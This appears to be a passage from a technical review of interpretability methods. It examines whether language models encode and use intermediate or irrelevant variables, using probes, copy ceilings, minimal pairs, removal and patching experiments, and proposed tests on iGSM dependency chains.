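*What do your logits know?* tested three models that take both images and text. Some images were photographs, and others were computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects. The models had to answer in one word whether a certain object, such as a gray sphere, was in the image. The paper then tested whether linear probes could predict features of the image from the hidden states at the position where the model answers. Other probes used only the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

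The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The last row comes from the photographs, with questions that were not about people, and the other rows come from the drawn scenes. The larger set of logits has two per layer, or roughly 70 to 80 in total.

| Feature | Guessing | Best hidden layer | Two highest logits | Larger set of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 14% | 85% |
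| Size of the object in the question | 50% | 89% | 56% | 81% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.27 |
| Whether the photograph shows a person | 50% | 94% | 50% | 73% |

The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", contain some information about noise in the image, which changes the model's answers, and very little else. A larger set of logits contains much of the missing information, although probes predict an attribute more accurately from the logits when the question mentioned it.

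Some irrelevant features were hard to read even from the hidden states. For the colours, shapes, sizes and materials of the other objects, probes on the best layer scored between 56% and 87% across the three models, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper calls its hidden-state results near-ceiling, which overstates the results for these features.

Most of these features are plainly visible in the image, so the model may carry them forward without computing much. Counting the other objects takes more computation, and an average error of 0.6 is far better than guessing. The paper mentions two reasons a model might keep such information: the residual stream tends to preserve the input (a byproduct explanation), and a general-purpose model has to be able to answer any follow-up question (a training-data explanation). The probe scores fit both explanations.

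### A digit that is present but hard to read

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested whether a model still encodes a plainly irrelevant detail when it starts to answer. Merin added a sentence such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches." to maths word problems, then made ten copies of each problem that differed only in the last digit of that number. Any difference between the copies' later hidden states must therefore come from the digit.

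The minimal-pair probe uses these differences. It subtracts the average hidden state of the ten copies from each copy's hidden state, trains a classifier on what remains, and tests it on other problems. The table compares it with an ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time. Both use hidden states at the last token of the prompt in Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs the same layers up to four times. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

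| What varies | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Digit in a number the problem needs | 92–97% | 15–23% |
| Digit in the irrelevant sentence | 96–100% | 14–30% |
| Colour word in the irrelevant sentence | 99–100% | 19–40% |

A minimal-pair probe trained only on needed digits also decoded the irrelevant digit with 78% to 97% accuracy, so the model encodes both in much the same way. Changing the irrelevant digit altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of cases, so the probe was not just detecting a different answer.

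An ordinary probe misses most of this because the digit's effect is small. Suppose changing the digit moves the hidden state by up to 1 unit in some direction, while changing to a different problem moves it by 10. You can then infer almost nothing about the digit from a reading of 3. Subtracting the average of the ten copies removes the problem's effect. More training data helped only a little. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B read a needed digit 52% of the time, compared with 86% for minimal pairs. On bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers, an ordinary probe on Ouro-1.4B read the digits of both numbers with at least 96% accuracy.

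A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, at least when the prompts vary a lot. But the minimal-pair probe needs other versions of the same problem, so it tests whether a digit is present and cannot decode a new prompt by itself.

Shalev Merin found needed digits in the same way in three other models, with average accuracies of 79% to 88%, but reports minimal-pair accuracies for the irrelevant sentence only for Ouro-1.4B. We would expect the shared code if an attention head copies tokens the same way in every context. The irrelevant digit would then be an input trace, though pretraining may also have favored keeping details that a later sentence could mention again.

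### What the older controls rule out

The oldest of the usual controls is a randomly initialised network. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) built it into their score in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. They used a classifier to predict which statements in a problem are needed for the answer, given only the last token's attention to each statement. If the classifier scored 0.8 on the trained model and 0.5 on the random one, they reported (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%.

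For a GPT-2 fine-tuned to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, the score was between 77% and 94%, compared with 6% to 26% before fine-tuning. On logic problems, the score for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 45% with four statements to 9% with 24, although the model still answered 86% of the longer problems correctly. The model may have separated needed from unneeded statements in a way that average attention doesn't show. Ye and colleagues later used their probe for needed quantities to look for the same distinction in hidden states.

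A probe may do clearly better on a trained network than on a random one just because training made copies of the input easier to read.

A probe with many parameters might also memorise its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A representation of grammar can't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

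| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe could have got most of its score by recognising words and memorising their labels. High selectivity makes that explanation less likely, but it does not show whether the language model or the probe combined the information, since a selective probe might still apply a simple rule to copies of the input.

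The random labels must be ones that the suspected shortcut would help a probe predict. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written solution will work. States from early in a solution work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

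Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a trainable prompt, so the pretrained model itself does the classifying. This method reached 74% on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on real ones, and would count as the least selective probe in a paper whose other tests found the opposite. The assumption that only the probe can learn random labels fails here, because the pretrained network helps to learn them. (V-probing, which also adapts the network's input, would have the same problem.)

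In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) addressed the concern that a probe might do the reasoning instead of the model. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text included the grid before and after each program but never in between. While the model wrote programs, probes could decode the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle, with a combined score of up to 82%.

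Jin and Rinard got lower accuracy when they trained probes to predict the results of running the program under altered rules, for example with "turn right" meaning a left turn. If the hidden states contained only the program's text and the probe had learned to run it, the real and altered rules should have been about equally easy to learn. The hidden states must therefore reflect the real meaning of the instructions more than the altered one. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes the next instruction.

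### The copy ceiling

Shalev Merin's protocol is to work out how well a probe could do if the hidden state contained only copies of the inputs. In the sum 47 + 38, for example, the last digits, a = 7 and b = 8, add up to 15, so the answer ends in 5 and 1 carries over. If the hidden state contains separate copies of a and b, a linear probe can assign a number u(a) to the first digit and v(b) to the second, and check whether u(a) + v(b) exceeds some threshold.

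A probe can predict the carry by setting u(a) = a and v(b) = b and outputting "yes" when u(a) + v(b) is more than 9. This rule is correct for all 100 pairs of digits, so a probe that reads the carry perfectly is not evidence that the model has added the digits.

The probe can't do the same for whether the sum is odd. Even with only the digits 0 and 1, it would need u(0) + v(1) and u(1) + v(0) to be above the threshold, and u(0) + v(0) and u(1) + v(1) to be below it. This is impossible because the first two expressions add up to the same total as the last two. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. If a probe gets all four right, the hidden state it uses must already combine the digits.

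Shalev Merin measures how accurately the same kind of probe performs on separate codes for the inputs, calls this accuracy the copy ceiling, and counts only accuracy above it. For the last digit of a sum, the ceiling was 10%, no better than guessing, because neither input digit alone gives any information about it. In Ouro-1.4B, a minimal-pair probe read the last digit of the sum with 71% accuracy before the answer began.

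So the model had combined the two digits, but it hadn't necessarily added them. In a second study, which scored remainders after division by 5, probe accuracy exceeded the copy ceiling for a + b by 37 percentage points and the ceiling for a − b by 46. The difference was easier to read than the sum, even though the prompts asked only for sums.

The network may mix its inputs nonlinearly, which would make many functions of them readable at once. This explanation is more likely than a general skill of subtracting numbers without being asked to. The results were similar on word problems with the answer a + b − c. After the second pass through Ouro's layers, the sum a + c, which these problems never need, exceeded its ceiling by 46 points. After the fourth pass, it exceeded its ceiling by only 9 points, while the needed sum, a + b, still exceeded its own by 22.

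### Swapping the operation

If a readable sum could be a product of mixing, the experimenter has to check whether the hidden state changes with the operation. Shalev Merin wrote pairs of problems that differ in one phrase. In one version somebody gives Maya b stickers, so the first step is a + b, and in the other somebody takes b stickers away, so it is a − b. After removing what copies of the inputs and the answer can explain, the test measures how much of the remaining variation in the hidden states each candidate accounts for. These are the figures for Ouro-1.4B just before it writes the last digit of the answer:

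| Problems | Share explained by a + b | Share explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| First step is a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| First step is a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed combination leads by 0.2 points in the first row and 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.45. Averaging the two leads cancels any fixed advantage of differences over sums, since that would lower one lead as much as it raised the other. The needed combinations explain 0.7% on average, so the ratio is about 0.64. (Shalev Merin gets 0.63 from unrounded figures.)

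To decide how large the ratio must be, Shalev Merin simulated 420 sets of hidden states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no computed first step. The largest ratio was 0.19. Multiplying this by 1.5 and rounding up gave a threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 new simulations reached.

Ouro passes, but the signal makes up less than 1% of the remaining variation and has another possible explanation. If Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, she has 47 left. The first step, a + b, gives 60, which ends in 0. Adding c, the 13 stickers she used, back to the answer gives the same last digit, because 7 + 3 = 10. Probing cannot show whether the model computed a + b on the way to the answer or whether the hidden state contains the answer combined with a copy of c.

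The original version of the test compared probe accuracies. It failed in a case with a known answer, where Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the result of an addition or subtraction. Probes could read even random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy there, so the right operation could not stand out. The revised version, based on shares of variation, passed two new checks with known answers, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. In later experiments with small transformers, it gave one false alarm in 270 simulations and detected a value wherever it was present, whether or not the model used it.

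### The clamp

To test whether a model uses a candidate value, Shalev Merin replaces only the part of the hidden state that encodes it. Merin first averages the hidden states for each possible value, which gives a small set of directions, and removes whatever these directions share with the codes for the copied inputs. For two problems with different values, Merin then replaces the first problem's component along the remaining directions with the second's and lets the model continue. The value counts as used if this produces the predicted output at least 10 percentage points more often than the same operation on random directions.

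In one experiment, clamping an intermediate result changed what the model later wrote in 30% of pairs. Removing the copied digit's directions reduced this to 2%. The 30% alone would have suggested that the model had already computed the intermediate result, when it was mostly carrying one of the digits from the problem.

The clamp also works where the answer is known. Applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result, it made the model write the other problem's result in 61% of pairs, while random directions never did. Applied to the written result, it changed the final answer four tokens later in 81% of pairs. These are easy cases, since the model is about to write the value or has just written it.

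Clamping a value after removing the directions it shares with the copies can miss a used value if their codes overlap too much. In five small transformers known to use an intermediate value, Shalev Merin removed so many shared directions that only 26% to 44% of the value's own directions were left. The clamp then detected the value in three of the five. In one of the other two, the result would have implied that the value was unused, though clamping without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs. In Ouro, clamping a + b without removing the copies changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Shalev Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses the value.

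### A country that the model has worked out but does not use

A pretrained model can also compute and use a value that it never writes. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", Qwen2.5-7B has to find the country before it can name the capital. Shalev Merin used 1,038 cities for which the model gave the right country and capital, and compared two positions, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

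| | Last token of the city's name | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 94–96% from layer 8 | 92–100% from layer 12 |
| Clamp on the country gives the other capital | 79% | 0% |
| Replacing the whole hidden state gives the other capital | 85% | 0% |

A probe would give almost the same result at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but in interventions on layers 8 to 16, only the hidden state at the city's name affects the capital the model gives. Spelling can't explain the probe's result at the end of the prompt, because the tokens of the city's name alone identified the country only 38% of the time.

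The example shows that a computed value, and not just a leftover copy of a word, can be readable at a position where changing it has no effect on the answer. The country is still relevant to the answer, so it isn't an irrelevant variable in the usual sense. The experiment measured only which capital the model named next, so the country could still be useful at that position for later words.

### Whether models work out sub-answers before writing a solution

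Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, asked when models compute the intermediate results of a problem like A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They gave nine models worked examples with every step written out (a chain of thought). For every position and layer, they trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to read the value of each variable. They counted a value as computed once the probe's accuracy passed 90%.

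The best probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9% before the written solution began, and with 100% and 97.4% during it. The patching results were consistent with this. When Kudo and colleagues replaced the hidden states over B's equation in the problem statement, the model still wrote the original value of B, but replacing them over the same equation in the written solution changed the value. They concluded that the models compute each result as they write it.

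One version of the task added an irrelevant equation, C = 4 + 5. Probes read C with at most 43.7% accuracy. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model has an efficient mechanism that does not derive unneeded variables, but their figures hardly support this. Before the solution began, the probe read the needed variable B only slightly better, at 47.7%, and in Qwen2.5-32B it read C slightly better than B (64.4% against 62.8%). The large difference appears only during the solution, where the model writes out B and never mentions C. In some other models, probes did read B more accurately than C before the solution, as in Llama 3.1 (27.2% against 18.5%).

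The worked examples could have made it predictable that the model would never need the third equation. Kudo and colleagues also tried a prompt with 50 varied examples, where this was no longer predictable, and the score for C stayed almost the same, at 43.3%. So there is no sign that Qwen2.5-7B leaves C out because C is predictably unnecessary.

Shalev Merin repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, and the results seem to contradict Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. The ordinary probe read B with 64% accuracy before the solution, and accuracy on combinations of B's two digits was 12 to 38 points above their copy ceiling. The 90% threshold was also unreliable, because the same kind of probe read one of the copied digits with only 59% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, although using minimal pairs gave perfect accuracy.

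The stricter tests did not confirm an early sub-answer. The readable combinations did not clearly match the problem's operation, and differences were easier to read than sums even in problems that needed sums. When the model writes out its solution, the protocol can't show whether it holds B in advance. In the usual format, replacing the hidden state at the end of B's equation or at the end of the prompt never changed the B that the model wrote, but Shalev Merin tried this on only 40 pairs.

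The evidence is better when the model has to answer immediately. Suppose one problem has A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, and another has A = 2 + B and B = 3 + 1. The answer to both is 6. If the model carried B's value forward separately, moving that value from the second problem into the first would give 1 + 4 = 5, which differs from the answer to both problems. Shalev Merin replaced the whole hidden state at every layer, at all five positions between B's equation and the token just before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. When the hidden states were replaced at the token of the digit that differed, the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could detect such an effect.

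This supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, at least for B by itself. But in a related test on pairs with different answers, replacing the same five positions produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore start to assemble the answer slightly early. All these tests used one model and small numbers, so larger models may well prepare more in advance.

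### Content, use and origin

The copy ceiling can help us design a better probe for dependencies in iGSM. In the simplest chain, Z depends on X if Z's line mentions E and E's line mentions X. Given separate copies of these two facts, a linear probe can detect whether both are true, just as it can detect a carry. The copy ceiling is therefore 100%, so even a perfect score would not show that the network had followed the chain.

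A different set of problems avoids this. In these problems, Z's line mentions either E or G, and exactly one of E and G is defined using X. Z depends on X only if the two choices match. This has the same structure as the odd-sum example, so a probe using only copies gets at most three of the four cases right. Adding a third possible intermediate, H, would help rule out generic mixing, because the experimenter could check whether matching names are easier to read than arbitrary pairings, such as E with G, G with H and H with E. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

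A successful probe would show that the hidden state contains the dependency itself, not only the individual lines. As the country example shows, this would not establish that the network uses the dependency. It also would not explain why the network encodes it, because all three explanations allow a trained network to contain such dependencies.

Shalev Merin's small transformers provide some evidence about origin, but only because two groups were trained differently. Each prompt gave two numbers to add or subtract, then six filler tokens, then a third number. The first group had to look up the sum or difference in a fixed table and add the third number, so it needed a value that never appears in the text. The second group received the same kinds of tokens, but its answer used the first two numbers separately and never required their sum or difference.

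In the first group, a probe decoded the intermediate result at the filler tokens with 90% to 100% accuracy in four models and about 64% in the fifth. Clamping showed no evidence that the models used the result there, but did show that they used it at an earlier token. In the second group, the probe decoded the result no better than it decoded random functions of the two numbers. So the networks did not compute the value when training didn't require it, but those that learned to compute it also encoded it in places where they didn't use it.

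This counts against the idea that transformers generally compute whatever their input allows. It is weaker evidence about iGSM, because the second group's task didn't require that kind of computation, whereas a model trained on iGSM has to work out dependencies in almost every problem.

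## Intervention tests for a variable that should not affect the answer

The usual way to test whether a model uses an encoding is to change the encoding and see whether the answer changes. This does not work for a variable that the answer does not depend on. In the problem X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2, where the model must find Y, an experimenter could erase the model's record that E depends on X. The right answer would still be 7, and all three explanations predict that the model would still give it. If the record comes from a general reasoning skill, the model does not need it to find Y. If the record only helps to predict the problem text, it plays no part in the solution, and if it is a byproduct, it helps with nothing at this point.

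A changed answer would not be much more informative, because it would most likely mean that the intervention had damaged something the model needs, such as the record that Y depends on X.

The experimenter therefore has to make E necessary, either by asking about it or by measuring a prediction that depends on it. The experiment also has to target E's dependence on X, because the model does need to work out that Y doesn't depend on E.

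### Removing a property

Removal tests of this kind go back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's last hidden states, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, which it had done with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

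| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
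| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries, but removing them did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, including phrase boundaries and the grammatical relation between words, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out even a strong correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property probes can read can still be unimportant.

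However, they are unimportant only for what happens after the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it appeared only when the word was hidden.

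### Depth and matching in bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran similar tests on models they had trained. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and they learned to predict balanced strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The researchers looked for three variables. Depth is the number of open brackets, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the string ([{}]). Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The third variable is the current open bracket, which the next closing bracket has to match.

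All three were decodable, but not equally well. A probe on the basic model identified the type of the current open bracket every time, but its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and with the true distance at only 0.35. The next table shows how much each intervention changed the model's accuracy at closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The distance tests used the basic strings, and the other tests used harder ones.

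| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions | 0 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | −0.014 |

The attention result is convincing. The models need to attend to the matching bracket, and blocking some other position barely matters.

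The result for depth is much weaker evidence. The accuracy score measures whether the model closes with the right type of bracket, which depends on the matching opening bracket, not on depth. Depth matters for predicting when the string can end, which is only at depth zero, and when the next token must close a bracket, which is at the maximum depth. The score measures neither prediction. The experiment therefore removed a variable that is irrelevant to the bracket type, and the model's answer stayed the same.

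The removal method also seems to miss variables that the model uses. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions for the current open bracket from the residual stream, accuracy fell far less than when they blocked attention. They infer that the model uses this variable in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But their patching experiment shows that after the second layer's attention step, the hidden state at the closing bracket is enough to produce the right answer. So the bracket's type must be in that hidden state, and removing the probe's directions did not erase it.

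Sharma and colleagues caution that directions that appeared unused in the residual stream help to compute the attention on which the model relies. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions. When the researchers removed the probed directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket, normally at least 0.98, fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. The directions probably appeared unused because the probes read the final layer's output, after the attention step. However, the researchers give no random baseline for this test, and the table shows that removing random directions from such a small model can do a lot of damage.

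### Criteria for saying that a model represents something

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the difference between represented and used information one of the five principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite research on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Another principle is that showing that a component matters is different from showing what it does. Blocking attention to the matching bracket shows that the models need it, and the patching experiment begins to show what they use it for.

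*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when hidden states represent a property. The right-hand column applies them to the example.

| Criterion | Meaning | The record that E depends on X |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about the property | A probe reads the dependence better than a baseline |
| Use | The system uses that information to perform a given task | Changing the record changes performance on that task |
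| Misrepresentation | The hidden states can be wrong about the property | A wrong record leads to a matching wrong output |

The second criterion is relative to a task, which is an advantage for irrelevant variables. The record about E cannot meet the criterion for the task of finding Y, but it could meet it for the task of predicting the problem text. However, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general, and therefore worse as explanations.

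The same paper rejects the misrepresentation criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for beliefs. Harding defends it as a way to explain a model's mistakes. The criterion would be useful here because models make some mistakes without any intervention. For example, if a model wrongly links E to a third quantity, W, and later computes W when asked for E, replacing the wrong record with a right one should correct the solution.

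### Asking about the variable afterwards

The following design creates a need for the record about E. It is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it on iGSM. It uses two problems that differ in a single name:

- **Original:** X = 3 + 2, W = 4 + 1, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2
- **Donor:** X = 3 + 2, W = 4 + 1, E = 3 + W, Y = X + 2

X and W both equal 5, so E is 8 and Y is 7 in both problems. The problems differ only in whether E depends on X or W. A model that writes minimal solutions should compute X before E in the original and W before E in the donor, so the first variable it names shows which dependence it followed.

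1. Run a question-last model on both problem statements, without a question, and save the hidden states.
2. Replace the part of the original's hidden states that encodes what E depends on with the corresponding part from the donor. Keep all the other saved states as they were.
3. Add a question about E and compare the probabilities of X and W as the first name in the solution.
4. Repeat the procedure with a question about Y. The model should still start with X.

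Attention covers only earlier text, so the hidden states over the problem statement are the same whichever question follows. A question about E therefore tests the same hidden states that are present when the question is about Y.

The patch should cover only positions after the token that names X in E's line. Patching that token amounts to editing the text, and the model would probably start with W even if it had stored nothing beyond that word. A better version adds the line Z = E + 1 after E's line, patches only the hidden states over Z's line, and asks for Z. Z's line has the same words in both problems, so any difference between its hidden states must come from what the model took from E's line. If the patch makes the model start with W, the model had gathered information about the chain before reading the question, and it uses that information.

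The experiment needs two positive controls. The first replaces the hidden states over the whole statement, at every layer, which makes the rest of the run identical to the donor's. This checks that the model starts with W in the donor problem. The second replaces the whole hidden state at only the positions under test, which shows how much those positions can affect the rest of the run. If this has no effect, there is no reason to look for a smaller part of the hidden state that does.

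The negative control is to patch a random subspace with as many directions as the probed one. Eight random directions out of 768 contain on average about 1% of the squared difference between two hidden states, so patching them moves the state only about a tenth as far as a full patch. Patching the probed directions will probably move it further, so the random patch should be scaled up to move the state the same distance.

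| Measurement after the patch | General reasoning | Training data | Byproduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name in the solution for E or Z | Shifts to W | Shifts to W if the record prepares for the question, but not if it only helps to predict problem text | No reason to expect a shift, though a shared circuit could leave a usable record |
| Answer to a new type of question, such as "Does E depend on X?" | Shifts | No reason to expect a shift | No reason to expect a shift |
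| Next sentence of the problem | May shift | Shifts if the record helps to predict problem text | No shift |

A shift in the first row would show that the model can use the record, but not why the record is there. Training on problems that put the question last rewards the model for preparing for a question about E, so both the general reasoning explanation and the training-data explanation predict a shift. The new type of question distinguishes better between the two explanations, although the model may need further training before it can answer such questions.

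If the model starts with W only when the patch includes the name in E's line, it probably looks up the dependence when it needs it. V-probing, which appends the names of the two quantities, could still score highly on such a model.

The experiment is harder in the question-first format. When the problem opens with a question about Y, E is irrelevant by the end of the statement, and a second question, about E, would have to follow the problem text. The model has never seen a problem in that form, so a failure with the patch would mean little unless the model could answer such questions without it.

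### Related experiments on stored relations

Some experiments on other tasks have a similar structure. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) replaces the stored hidden states for one part of a text and freezes the later ones so the change can't spread through them, then measures the effect on the model's answers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) uses statements such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Moving Llama 2's hidden states along one direction changed which object the model gave in answer to a later query about a box's contents. Most of the objects are irrelevant to any one query, so this is good evidence that a model can store relations before it needs them. But a single clause states each relation, so the model does not have to work out a chain.

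*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) comes closer to testing a chain, because its texts describe swaps of the boxes' contents before asking about them. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction mainly affected the box mentioned there. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect across all the boxes. The paper concludes that information about the swap is present before the question, but the model mostly works out the result when it retrieves the answer. If the same were true of iGSM, the model would store single lines while reading and connect them afterwards. However, a patch at one full stop could miss a result that the model had spread over several positions.

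*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) shows that the result of a patch can depend on its token position. In CodeLlama-13B, changing the signal that an object had left a box worked at the object's token but not at the box's token. A single failed patch is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a record.

### Measuring the next sentence of the problem

A variant of the design, also a proposal, needs no question about E. It uses the rule that iGSM dependencies are never circular. Suppose the model has read E = 3 + X and Z = E + 1, and the next line begins "X =". Neither E nor Z can appear in that line, because both depend on X. If a donor problem has E = 3 + W instead, both can appear there.

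The experimenter patches the hidden states over Z's line and measures the probability that Z comes next. If the model uses a stored record of the chain to predict the text, that probability should rise from near zero towards that of the permitted names. If the line begins "W =" instead, the same patch should lower the probability of Z, because Z now appears to depend on W. Damage to the hidden states is unlikely to produce both effects.

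This would test Davis's objection more directly than a late question, because it measures the prediction of the problem text itself. It also works in the question-first format. A positive result would show that the trained model uses the record to predict text, but finding out why training produced the record would still require something like Rofin and colleagues' gradient method. If the patch had no effect but patching the whole statement did, the encoding of chains would be harder to explain by their value for predicting problem text.

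### Patches that create a new pathway

These designs require finding the part of the hidden state that encodes a relation. One method, distributed alignment search, learns directions along which patching produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

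Suppose the input is 1 and the donor input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The donor is 4 higher on the first unit. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units divides this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had found where the network stores x. But the third unit, which normally carries x to the output, hasn't changed. The patch has used the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

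This is a particular danger for irrelevant variables. An encoding that varies with E's dependence but affects nothing would behave like the first unit. A method that searches for directions with a large effect could combine this unused encoding with a dormant direction and make it look used.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2. The model had to fill in the last name in sentences where Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone, so the right name is Mary. The researchers patched information about the order of the names and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At a 100% reduction the two names score equally on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher. The study compared the residual stream with an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately.

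| Location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without the part that the next matrix cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, the effect remained without that part, and Makelov and colleagues regard the direction they found there as genuine.

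In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In the three-unit network, they apply the same test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part that does not affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

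That figure depends on whether the remaining direction, which is shorter than the original, is scaled back to length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues do not scale it. Scaling raises the output to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction. Without scaling, the misleading direction does better than the right one (2.6 against 1.8). Their objection therefore holds for the toy network, where the test cannot distinguish the two directions. It is less of a problem in GPT-2, because the MLP layer there leaves up to 768 directions after the removal, whereas the toy network has a single output and leaves only one.

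They also point out that the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the preference is substantial, because several components usually contribute to one prediction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if you split a hidden state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP layer, the effect was 46.7% for the part and −8% for the whole, so the effect of the rest must be roughly −55 percentage points.

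Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective. When distributed alignment search is trained to maximize the effect, it usually finds directions with a larger effect than the whole state. Changing only the objective, so that the search is trained to match the effect the network itself produces, removes most of the excess.

The late-question experiment should therefore choose its directions by a method that doesn't optimize for changing the answer, such as taking the average difference in the model's state between problems where E depends on X and problems where E depends on W. It should also report the effect of patching these directions alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same positions. This comparison would show that the MLP direction in GPT-2 is misleading, but it would miss the misleading direction in the three-unit network, where both patches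 give 5.

### Backup mechanisms

Interventions can also miss an encoding that the model uses, because other components may take over. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers remove attention heads from a model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in models trained to match verbs with their subjects. Blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both.

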